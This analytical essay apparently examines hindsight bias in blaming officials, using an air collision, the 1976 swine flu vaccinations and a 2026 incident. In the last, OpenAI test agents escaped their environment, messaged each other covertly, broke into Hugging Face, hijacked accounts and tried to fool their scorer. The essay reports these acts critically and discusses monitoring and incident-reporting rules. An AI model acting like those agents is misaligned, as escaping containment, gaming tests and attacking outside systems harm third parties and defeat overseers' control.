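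In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to keep driving when a dust storm threatened. Everyone had the same information about the probability of damage, but those who had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made the danger feel smaller.

The description of a near miss can change how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and oil drilling. People took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as one that almost happened.

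This could explain why Washington's controllers and the FAA's managers reacted so differently. In 2013, the controllers had seen two aircraft nearly collide and wanted to move the route. The staff who reviewed the 874 flagged encounters saw aircraft that had mostly followed the rules and landed safely. But the experiments used short fictional stories and simulations, and the FAA's managers may have had other reasons for inaction, such as reluctance to upset the Army or bureaucratic delay. Near misses probably matter less in the MAX case, because the FAA's engineers had seen a real crash and predicted in writing that more would follow.

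### The final report and what changed

The NTSB put the FAA first in its statement of probable cause, blaming it for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, failing to review its routes and data, not acting on recommendations, and relying too much on visual separation. It also named the overloaded control tower, where one controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet. The Army had not made sure that its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be, and the helicopter was above its altitude limit. FAA officials admitted at the NTSB's hearing that they had missed the signs of risk.

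ALPA's *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026), an article from the pilots' union, reports that Homendy called the collision "100 percent preventable". This means that the collision could have been avoided, not that it could have been foreseen, and it is almost certainly true, since closing Route 4 during landings on runway 33 would have kept the two aircraft apart. The controllers' proposals and the missing annual reviews are much better evidence that the FAA deserves blame, because both would count against it even if the helicopter had passed safely under the jet.

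The FAA restricted helicopters around the airport immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025 it removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts and barred the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. By January 2026 it had removed the whole route and redrawn several others. It also checked helicopter routes at other airports for similar conflicts, using the kind of radar data it had not examined before.

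The NTSB made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In one, it asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters happen. If that database had existed in 2024, anyone could have checked whether 85 very close encounters in 39 months was unusual for an airport of that size.

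## The 1976 swine flu vaccinations and the disaster that did not come

Inquiries usually examine officials who did too little, because an inquiry seldom follows when a predicted disaster does not happen. The American swine flu programme of 1976 is an exception. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never arrived, and the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked two Harvard professors to study how officials had made the decision. Their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), draws on official files and interviews with the people involved.

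### From Fort Dix to a national programme

In January 1976 many recruits fell ill at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infectious diseases, found that he and three others had caught a flu virus normally found in pigs. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 would have had immunity to it. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, so it was clearly passing from person to person. But only 13 were known to have fallen ill from it, and searches in the rest of New Jersey, at other Army camps and abroad found no second outbreak.

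On 10 March CDC's director, David Sencer, met his outside advisers on vaccines. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure aloud. They agreed that manufacturers should start making vaccine at once, because it grows in hens' eggs and takes months to produce. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop and store the vaccine instead of using it. A *New York Times* reporter at the meeting recalled that nobody answered him.

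Three days later Sencer finished a memo that described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and recommended vaccinating the whole population of 213 million in three months. On 15 March David Mathews, the health secretary, wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976". A week later President Ford's advisers told him that the probability was unknown. Ford announced the programme on 24 March and asked Congress for $135 million.

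### The side effect and the halt

Vaccinations began on 1 October, about three months late, mainly because insurers would not cover the manufacturers, who refused to bottle the vaccine until Congress dealt with the liability. Within two weeks, three elderly people died after getting their shots at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states stopped vaccinating. A CDC official then pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies die each day. Some people were therefore certain to die within a day of vaccination, and CDC could have explained this before the programme started.

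The next alarm, which was real, came in November, when a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes kill. A CDC physician showed no interest in a single case, but within a week Minnesota had three more, and reports followed from Alabama and New Jersey. On 16 December the government suspended the programme. Early figures suggested that vaccination raised the risk of the syndrome elevenfold, to about 1 in 105,000, and that the risk of dying from it was 1 in 2 million. *Neurological Manifestations of Influenza Vaccination*, a medical review, gives a similar estimate of one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

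Califano's department decided at the end of January 1977 to replace Sencer. Officials felt that he had run CDC for too long and that swine flu had made him less effective. The news leaked on 7 February, during a public meeting about flu vaccine. Reporters watched Califano take Sencer aside, and many people concluded that Califano had sacked him on the spot.

### Was vaccination worth it?

The Hand formula applies to a false alarm in the same way as to a disaster. The programme's cost is fairly easy to estimate. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published an economic analysis the day before vaccinations began. They assumed $0.50 per person for the vaccine and $0.50 for giving it, or $213 million for the whole country.

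The benefit depends on how bad the pandemic would have been. The flu of 1957 killed more than 60,000 Americans. Swine flu had been mild when it last circulated among people in the 1920s, so a pandemic with perhaps 10,000 deaths was also possible. Suppose that half the population accepted the vaccine and that it prevented two thirds of the deaths among them. The programme would then prevent a third of all deaths, and it would be worth its cost if the probability of a pandemic was above

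$213 million ÷ (⅓ × deaths × value of a life).

| Deaths in a pandemic | Break-even probability, life valued at $1 million | Break-even probability, life valued at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 60,000 (as in 1957) | 1.1% | 11% |
| 500,000 (as in 1918) | 0.13% | 1.3% |

If a life is valued at $1 million, vaccinating everyone was better than doing nothing at every probability of a pandemic in the experts' range, from 2% to 20%, provided that the expected pandemic was at least as bad as that of 1957. If the expected pandemic was mild, vaccinating everyone was better only if its probability was above about 6%.

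Schoenbaum and his colleagues were less favourable. They took the probability to be 10% and the total cost of an epidemic to be over $6 billion, and found that offering the vaccine to everyone would not bring the largest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted. Their figures seem to put a low value on life, since $6 billion spread over 60,000 deaths is only $100,000 each. (In the end, fewer than a third of adults got the vaccine.)

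The advisers gave Neustadt and Fineberg their estimates of 2% to 20% after the pandemic had failed to appear, so hindsight bias could have made them remember lower odds than they had believed. But Schoenbaum and his colleagues published an estimate of 10%, which is within that range, before anyone knew how the winter would turn out.

### Keeping the vaccine in storage

Doing nothing was not the only alternative. The government could have bought the vaccine, stored it, and started vaccinating after a second outbreak. This would have saved the $107 million cost of giving the injections if no pandemic came, but it would have cost lives if one came and spread faster than the vaccinators could work. Vaccinating immediately was therefore better if

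p × (lives lost by waiting) × $1 million > (1 − p) × $107 million,

where p is the probability of a pandemic. In a pandemic like that of 1957, immediate vaccination would have saved about 20,000 lives. At a probability of 2%, it was the better choice if waiting would lose more than about 5,200 of them. At 20%, it was better if waiting would lose more than about 430.

The choice depended on how fast the country could vaccinate. Sencer's staff thought that most vaccination programmes would take two to three months, that immunity would take another two weeks to develop, and that a pandemic strain could spread across the country in less than two months. Some sceptical state officials later said they could have done it in six weeks or two months. In June, Albert Sabin, who had developed a polio vaccine, proposed training local volunteers to vaccinate a whole area within a day or two. In its written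 reply, the CDC assumed that emergency clinics would close on Sundays and that many of their workers would be new recruits.

On these numbers, Sencer's choice in March was defensible, though the calculation leaves out unknown side effects, which were Alexander's main worry. The choice became harder to defend as months passed without another outbreak. Once the probability of a pandemic fell below about 0.5%, the injections were not worth their cost, even if stockpiling the vaccine instead would have saved nobody. But officials had never stated a probability, so they had no estimate to revise. As Neustadt and Fineberg point out, Ford had no reason to change course while his advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.

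By December the vaccine's side effect mattered too. If we count only deaths, the vaccine made an average person safer if the chance of a pandemic like that of 1957 was above roughly 0.3%. Doctors had found only one case of swine flu that autumn that they could not trace directly to pigs, so the chance may well have been lower than that, and stopping the vaccinations was sensible.

### Which criticisms depend on hindsight

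Alexander's unanswered question is the best evidence against Sencer. Only the vaccine order was urgent, but Sencer's memo combined it with the decision to vaccinate everyone, which could have waited. Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer should at least have named a trigger for starting the injections, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. This criticism would be just as fair if the pandemic had come.

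Mathews's letter was also wrong when he wrote it. None of the advisers had projected a million deaths, and most thought a pandemic of any kind was unlikely. De Bernardinis made the opposite mistake in L'Aquila when he described a small risk as no risk.

The planning had other faults that people could see at the time. On 25 March several outside scientists urged officials to test two doses of the vaccine on children, but the first trials tested only one. The June results showed that one dose either gave children too little protection or caused too many reactions. Michael Hattwick, who ran CDC's surveillance of the programme, expected some neurological complications and considered Guillain-Barré syndrome a likely one, but nobody planned what to tell the public if he found it.

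Much of the ridicule, however, arose because no pandemic came. Richard Krause, who directed the federal institute for infectious disease research in 1976, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) that someone called it the first time officials had been "blamed for an epidemic that did not take place". A vaccine against a 10% risk is not a waste of money if the pandemic never comes, just as a fire extinguisher is not a waste if there is no fire. The cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome were a real harm, but they would have seemed minor if swine flu had killed 60,000 people.

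Harsh critics are not necessarily biased by hindsight. Harry Schwartz of the *New York Times* called the programme a "fiasco" five days after the halt, but he had been questioning it in editorials since February. Neustadt and Fineberg go further than the arithmetic supports when they conclude that mass vaccination without clear evidence of danger was a mistake, and that "some people have to die" somewhere in the world before such evidence exists. Waiting for that evidence is reasonable if vaccinators can catch up with the virus, but it could lead to many deaths if they cannot.

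The officials' own memories also need checking. Sencer and Millar (2006) write in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that CDC deliberately played down the comparison with 1918. But the second fact listed in Sencer's memo is that a related virus killed 450,000 Americans in that pandemic.

### Blame for false alarms and for misses

Baron and Hershey's students thought worse of a physician whose patient died, and people can make the same error about an official whose precaution turns out to be unnecessary. Knowing the outcome makes the warning look clear after a disaster and flimsy after a false alarm, so the official seems either negligent or hysterical. Critics said that Krause had overreacted to swine flu, and later that he had dithered over AIDS between 1981 and 1984. He thinks that officials may have acted too soon on swine flu and too slowly on AIDS, so being criticized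 from both sides does not prove that an official was right.

If people judge only by outcomes, an official who acts on a 10% risk will look foolish nine times out of ten. At that risk, an official who cares only about avoiding blame will act only if she expects the blame for a missed disaster to be more than nine times as bad as the blame for a false alarm. At a risk of 2%, it would have to be more than 49 times as bad. A missed pandemic could easily do hundreds of times as much harm as an unnecessary precaution, but the official's penalty doesn't grow in proportion, because she can lose little more than her job. Judging by outcomes should therefore make officials too passive about very rare disasters.

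Voters may add to this problem. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. They estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage, but found that voters rewarded the president's party only for relief after a disaster. Politicians who want votes therefore have more reason to spend on relief than on preparedness.

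Other researchers doubt that voters are so short-sighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, which found more support for preparedness than legislators tend to assume. Both findings could be right if voters like preparedness when they think about it but rarely notice who paid for it, since a levee that holds back a flood attracts less attention than a relief cheque.

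In 1976, however, fear of blame pushed officials towards action. A senior health official warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Mathews later said that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a chance of 2% or 5% had seemed too low to act on. One of Ford's aides called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because it would leak if they rejected it. This case probably differed from ordinary preparedness because the warning was in writing and was linked to the 1918 pandemic. An official who ignored it would have been easy to blame, whereas it is hard to identify the official who failed to build a particular levee.

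*The Blame Game* (2011), by the political scientist Christopher Hood, describes how officials protect themselves from blame. Some use excuses and well-timed announcements. Others pass responsibility to another body or choose policies that expose them to less blame, for instance by following a fixed procedure or withdrawing from a risky activity. Several people did such things in 1976. Ford's deputy budget director wanted the scientists to commit themselves publicly before the president decided, and the manufacturers would not bottle vaccine until someone else took on the legal risk. Hood thinks some blame avoidance is useful because it can make officials more careful. Asking the scientists to state their views openly was a good idea whatever the motive, but Ford's meeting with them failed to bring out their doubts. When he asked whether anyone objected, nobody spoke. One expert later told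 Neustadt and Fineberg that he regretted not saying they should wait until they were sure the threat was real.

Sencer and Millar argue that when lives are at stake, officials should err on the side of overreaction. The expected losses support this up to a point, but false alarms also reduce trust. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that CDC had been almost the last federal agency that journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". If people ignore CDC's next warning because of this one, some of the resulting deaths are harms of the 1976 programme that nobody included in the calculation.

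## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (OpenAI develops ChatGPT, and an agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own.) Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI said its agents were responsible, and people immediately began to argue about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in.

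No regulator was supervising the test, so most of the blame has fallen on OpenAI. Some critics also blame governments for leaving such tests unsupervised.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

Most of the dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission | One internal team noticed some of this in late May |
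| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking a test of hacking ability | The staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity caused an outage, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
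| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| 19–20 July | A new alert drew attention to other activity by the agents | Staff investigated and found the link to Hugging Face |

On 17 July, OpenAI was still unaware of its role in the attack and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

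In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. OpenAI's technical report describes some similar activity that month, but investigators reconstructed it after the breach, so the report does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew about it in May.

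On 29 September *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the breach because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the opening of the article, which says that the employees "were ignored". The reply is worse for the executives than silence, because it suggests that they understood the warning and put the schedule first.

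A large company probably receives many emails raising concerns, and reporters look for the ones that proved right. But these two employees had identified a specific gap, and the *Times* saw their emails, which are better evidence than anyone's memory of giving a warning.

OpenAI's technical report said that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said "should have". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, rightly calls this difference important. "Could have" means only that a faster response was possible, while "should have" adds that the signals gave staff enough reason to respond at the time, without the benefit of hindsight.

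The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than either version, since an earlier response might not have prevented the breach. The article also says that OpenAI "knew in late May" that models were reaching the internet, though more exactly, one team had seen it happen. The staff who investigated the June alert also learned of the agents' messages, but the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about them or see why they mattered. Judge Billi made a similar simplification in L'Aquila when he treated seven men as a group with shared knowledge. The division of knowledge between teams defends individual managers better than it defends OpenAI, because the company is responsible for passing warnings from one team to another.

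### Ability, willingness and scale

Whether anyone could have foreseen the breach depends on which part of it is in question. Someone could have known that the models were able to break into a company without expecting them to try, or expected an attempt without imagining hundreds of agents working together.

The models' ability was the most predictable part of the breach. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that expert assessments and several independent benchmarks had already pointed to it. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found that two leading models could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task it estimated would take human experts several working days. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, later took part in the breach. The security firm Irregular had seen the same model discover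 new weaknesses in widely used software.

Epoch AI made this argument after the event, but several groups had run the tests beforehand. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* makes the same point and has the same author as the Epoch AI article, so the two pieces count as one opinion. OpenAI had better evidence than any outsider. It was running the test to measure how well its models could hack, and it had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability.

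Older warnings are much weaker evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), experts had said for years that AI models would one day be able to carry out such an attack. Such a warning, like the 1995 paper that forecast an earthquake in L'Aquila by 2015, gives little reason to stop a particular test in a particular week.

Whether the models would attempt a break-in was less certain. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that "in some sense, this isn't new or surprising". He saw the breach as the natural result of AI models having cheated on tests for years and recently becoming as good at hacking as the best humans. His view was not only hindsight, since in April 2025 he had helped publish *AI 2027*, a scenario which argued that training agents to succeed at tasks would teach them goals their developers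 had not intended.

Alexander later overstated his case. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he called the breach "the world's most predictable thing" and criticised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for letting it surprise him. But in the same post he accepted that it had been "just barely" plausible that AI would not try to hack people. He had also guessed that the unreleased model was GPT-6, and had to withdraw this. Their disagreement fits the pattern that Roese and Vohs describe between bystanders and people in charge. (Altman had said only that this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", which is not a claim that nobody could have foreseen it.)

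METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a better record of what people expected. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had studied the most capable internal models of four companies, including OpenAI. By late May it had publicly reported that agents plausibly had the "means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments (groups of agents that run without humans' knowledge or permission). It did not think agents could make these deployments hard to shut down, but it expected this to change substantially in the coming months.

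The July breach did not quite fit METR's description, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. It was close, though, since the agents cooperated for days without permission and without anyone noticing. But METR's forecast was weakened by the word "plausibly". A summer without a breach would not have proved it wrong, so METR can't get full credit for being right.

OpenAI had evidence from its own agents' behavior and did not need to rely on outside forecasts. By 5 July the agents had reached the internet without permission and taken control of an internal service. It was still uncertain whether they would attack another company, but staff could no longer assume that agents would stay within the limits of a test.

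Hardly anyone foresaw the scale. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, has said that she at first wrongly assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. She thought that talk of agents leaving each other notes might be a garbled account of something more ordinary. She also expected the agents to want the test answers, but most were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

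Cotra knew the breach had happened but still pictured it as far smaller than it was. Outsiders who didn't know about it could hardly have done better. She wrote her account after learning its true scale, and hindsight bias would have made her remember her first guesses as more accurate than they were, so they may have been even further off.

OpenAI did not need to foresee the scale of the breach, just as TEPCO's directors, in the Tokyo High Court's view, did not need to foresee the full size of the tsunami. The possibility that even one agent would get out and enter someone else's system was a reason to take precautions. The number of agents affects how much harm they could do, and therefore how much a precaution is worth.

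OpenAI's own figures make it hard to accept its description of the breach as an "outlier scenario" that came from a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. Tasks that looked impossible were not rare, since none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%). The agents' messages in May also started when an agent could not get a file it needed and asked other agents for it. OpenAI counted the unsolved tasks only after the breach, but it could have done so earlier.

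### The alerts that led to nothing

As in most of the earlier cases, nobody has published the number of similar warnings that led to nothing.

The number would depend heavily on what counts as similar. A tool that watches for suspicious network activity may raise many alerts, and an agent taking a hacking test could set it off without doing anything wrong, so the alert of 27 June was weak evidence by itself. Staff then investigated and found agents using an unauthorised channel to communicate and to move around the network. Confirmed cases like this are probably much rarer than alerts, and they are the right comparison because the staff on call knew they had a confirmed case when they let the test continue.

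METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is the nearest thing to a public count. In June 2026, before the breach, it listed 44 incidents in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR thought routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

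This list shows that such behaviour was well known before July, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many times agents ran without incident. METR took 18 of the cases from its own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 instances of cheating and kept the most interesting. Another 21 come from reports by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, about its own models, and only three come from OpenAI. This may be because Anthropic publishes more rather than because its agents behave worse. METR acknowledges that companies may also have hidden or missed more serious incidents.

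The list also doesn't show how often an incident leads to serious harm. Even if none of the 44 incidents had, that would be weak reassurance, just as it was for the 85 close encounters near Washington that ended safely.

After the breach, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). If three leading companies had such incidents, the base rate was probably not very low. But nobody could have used this information in June unless the companies had told each other.

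Some earlier fears about AI did not come true. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. People who remembered this had some reason to discount later warnings from AI companies. But the GPT-2 case was about how people might misuse a published model, so it is very weak evidence of what to expect from agents that are already breaking the rules of a test.

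### What OpenAI should have done

Pausing the test in June may have been worthwhile even if most similar alerts came to nothing. Suppose a one-day pause would have cost $100,000 and a break-in $100 million. The second figure is a rough stand-in rather than an estimate of the damage. It is the amount that Astral Codex Ten says Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, wanted after the breach, partly to build cyber defences. By the Hand formula, the pause was worth its cost if it had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the break-in, so OpenAI could have broken even with 999 false alarms for each break-in it prevented.

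However, a pause would have helped only if someone had used it to work out what the agents were doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of tests that OpenAI started after the July repairs, so pausing the June test for a day would probably have changed nothing.

Monitoring the tests would have been a more useful precaution. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. On the same assumptions, monitoring would have been worth up to $1 million for every percentage point it took off the chance of a break-in. The two employees had complained about the lack of monitoring, so this criticism does not depend on hindsight.

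It is less clear how well monitoring would have worked. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But it also says it used hindsight from its investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. If the current monitors include those improvements, OpenAI is in a similar position to the seismologists who found a strong warning signal in the L'Aquila tremors after they knew when the earthquake had struck. A fairer test would run OpenAI's June monitors on the July records and also count the false alarms.

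As with L'Aquila, a useful test is whether each criticism would still be fair if the agents had never touched Hugging Face. Criticism of the failure to pass on what the team saw in May would be. OpenAI had deliberately cut agents off from the internet, so if one got through, the barrier had failed whatever the agent did next. The decision of 27 June is easier to excuse, because the staff on call were watching a hacking test and may have thought they were seeing an unusually inventive attempt at it.

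The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it had found, but its agents had already got around its controls in more than one way, and it had little reason to think they would not find another. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Restarting might still have looked reasonable to leaders who thought they were dealing with an ordinary security fault, but colleagues in at least two parts of the company could have told them it was not one.

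### What the investigations left out

METR carried out the main outside investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full records of agents' actions and reasoning. Because there was so much material, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The investigation was about the agents' behaviour, so it could not settle what OpenAI's staff should have foreseen. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. The events of May, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for preventing another breach were out of scope. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's technical report, which it had not seen before publication.

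OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. Their caution is understandable, but a court or public inquiry would not depend on companies' invitations.

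The public record of the warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI. A company seldom invents embarrassing facts about itself, so the dates in its report are probably reliable, but OpenAI may have left things out. The employees' emails, for example, became public only when the *Times* wrote about them a month later. The report covers mainly technical lessons, and OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave. Two of the most important questions are whom the team told in May and what the staff on call knew when they let the June test continue.

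Getting answers from employees may become harder. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three of them, who say it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to put warnings in writing, which would leave future reviewers with fewer dated records.

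### Governments and lawmakers

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, directed most of his anger at OpenAI's management but also complained that "government does nothing to stop them". In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch wrote that companies should have to report serious incidents, keep records of what untested models do, and let independent auditors watch how they use models internally. Linch added that "we should've done this years ago".

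Both wrote after the breach, but others had made the same criticism before it. In May, Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* objected that no federal framework required companies to undergo independent assessment of these risks. METR's study of the four companies, for instance, was voluntary, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

There is no sign that anyone in government had the warnings, so it would be unfair to say that officials missed them. Before Fukushima, the Japanese regulator could have insisted on a tsunami calculation, and the FAA had the radar data on helicopters near Washington. Here the evidence was inside a private company, and even its own leaders had not put it together. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach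 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after the FBI had been told.

Existing reporting rules were of little use. California's AI safety law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the state found that the breach did not meet the law's threshold. The European Union's AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking, so it is doubtful whether the Act covered the breach. The question is harder because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal-only model, was also involved.

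Even if both laws had applied, the resulting report would have described a break-in that Hugging Face had already announced. A report of what the team saw in May would have been far more useful to a regulator, but nobody outside OpenAI had suffered any obvious harm by then.

Officials have had more power since the breach than they had before it. Sabin reports that in late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. These steps could contribute more to a fair judgement than further commentary, because they may reveal what staff wrote in May and June, before knowing the outcome.

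The case against Congress depends on when it should have acted. METR's warning appeared less than two months before the breach, which is too little time to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it. Critics who say Congress should have acted years ago avoid this problem, but the evidence was weaker then. In 2023 or 2024, a lawmaker would have had to rely on general arguments about future AI, from a field whose earlier warnings about GPT-2 had not come true. Those arguments were a poor basis for an expensive system of licences, but a better one for requiring companies to report when a model escapes its test environment, since that rule would cost very little if no model ever escaped.

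By the time Astral Codex Ten wrote about the breach, members of Congress had proposed two relevant bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted AI developers to publish arguments that their systems are safe, report critical incidents and submit to audits. Alexander thought it might be too early to credit the breach for their bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn off their AI systems quickly. Such a switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because OpenAI's staff could already have stopped the test and decided they did not need to.

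## Rules for reviewing AI incidents and their overseers

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no law clearly required OpenAI to report it or let outsiders investigate. Researchers and officials have since proposed rules for both. Most of these rules would give reviewers more facts, but only some would help them judge those facts as they looked before the outcome.

### More facts and fairer judgement

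GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. Kara made seven recommendations to lawmakers. Companies would have to report near misses as well as incidents, including those that happen during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the serious ones. The law would specify which data companies must keep, and a pilot "safe harbour" would protect companies that report early and candidly. Kara also wants better ways to trace an AI agent to whoever runs it, and checks that companies fix what went wrong and share the lessons.

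*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need to work out why an agent misbehaved. They need complete activity logs, which show the agent's instructions, written reasoning and actions. They also need details of the tools it used, such as a browser, and documents on how the developer built and changed the system. In serious cases, they may need the same version of the model to rerun the incident.

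In July 2026 METR called for independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs had taught a model to misbehave, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would run the models, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, which could take months.

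In October, the US federal agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The agencies ask companies to decide in advance how they will score an incident's severity, to preserve evidence, to notify the government, and to strengthen containment before restarting any agents.

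| Measure | Who proposes it | What it does about hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting near misses | GovAI; NIST, NSA and CISA | Helps, because reviewers can count the warnings that came to nothing |
| Setting severity criteria in advance | NIST, NSA and CISA | Helps, because nobody can fit the criteria to the outcome |
| Counting similar behaviour in training | METR | Helps, because it shows how common the behaviour is |
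| Keeping logs and documents | GovAI; Ezell and colleagues | Corrects faulty memories, but reviewers can still read selectively |
| Independent investigation | GovAI; METR | Removes a conflict of interest, but outsiders know the outcome too |
| Finding the root cause | METR | May make hindsight bias worse |
| Safe harbour | GovAI | Only supplies more candid facts |

Root-cause investigations help prevent future incidents, but a convincing causal story makes an event seem inevitable. If a report correctly traces a break-in to a training run in March, many readers will conclude that somebody should have noticed the problem then.

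Near-miss reports are the most useful item for a fair review, because nobody can currently count false alarms. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely used system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have them. Public databases cannot replace such a system. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in one of the largest, the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports. Since its editors began recording official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

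There may be many false alarms to count. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that researchers who investigated worrying model behaviour have mostly found harmless explanations. If the same is true inside companies, a regulator's files will soon be full of reports that led to nothing.

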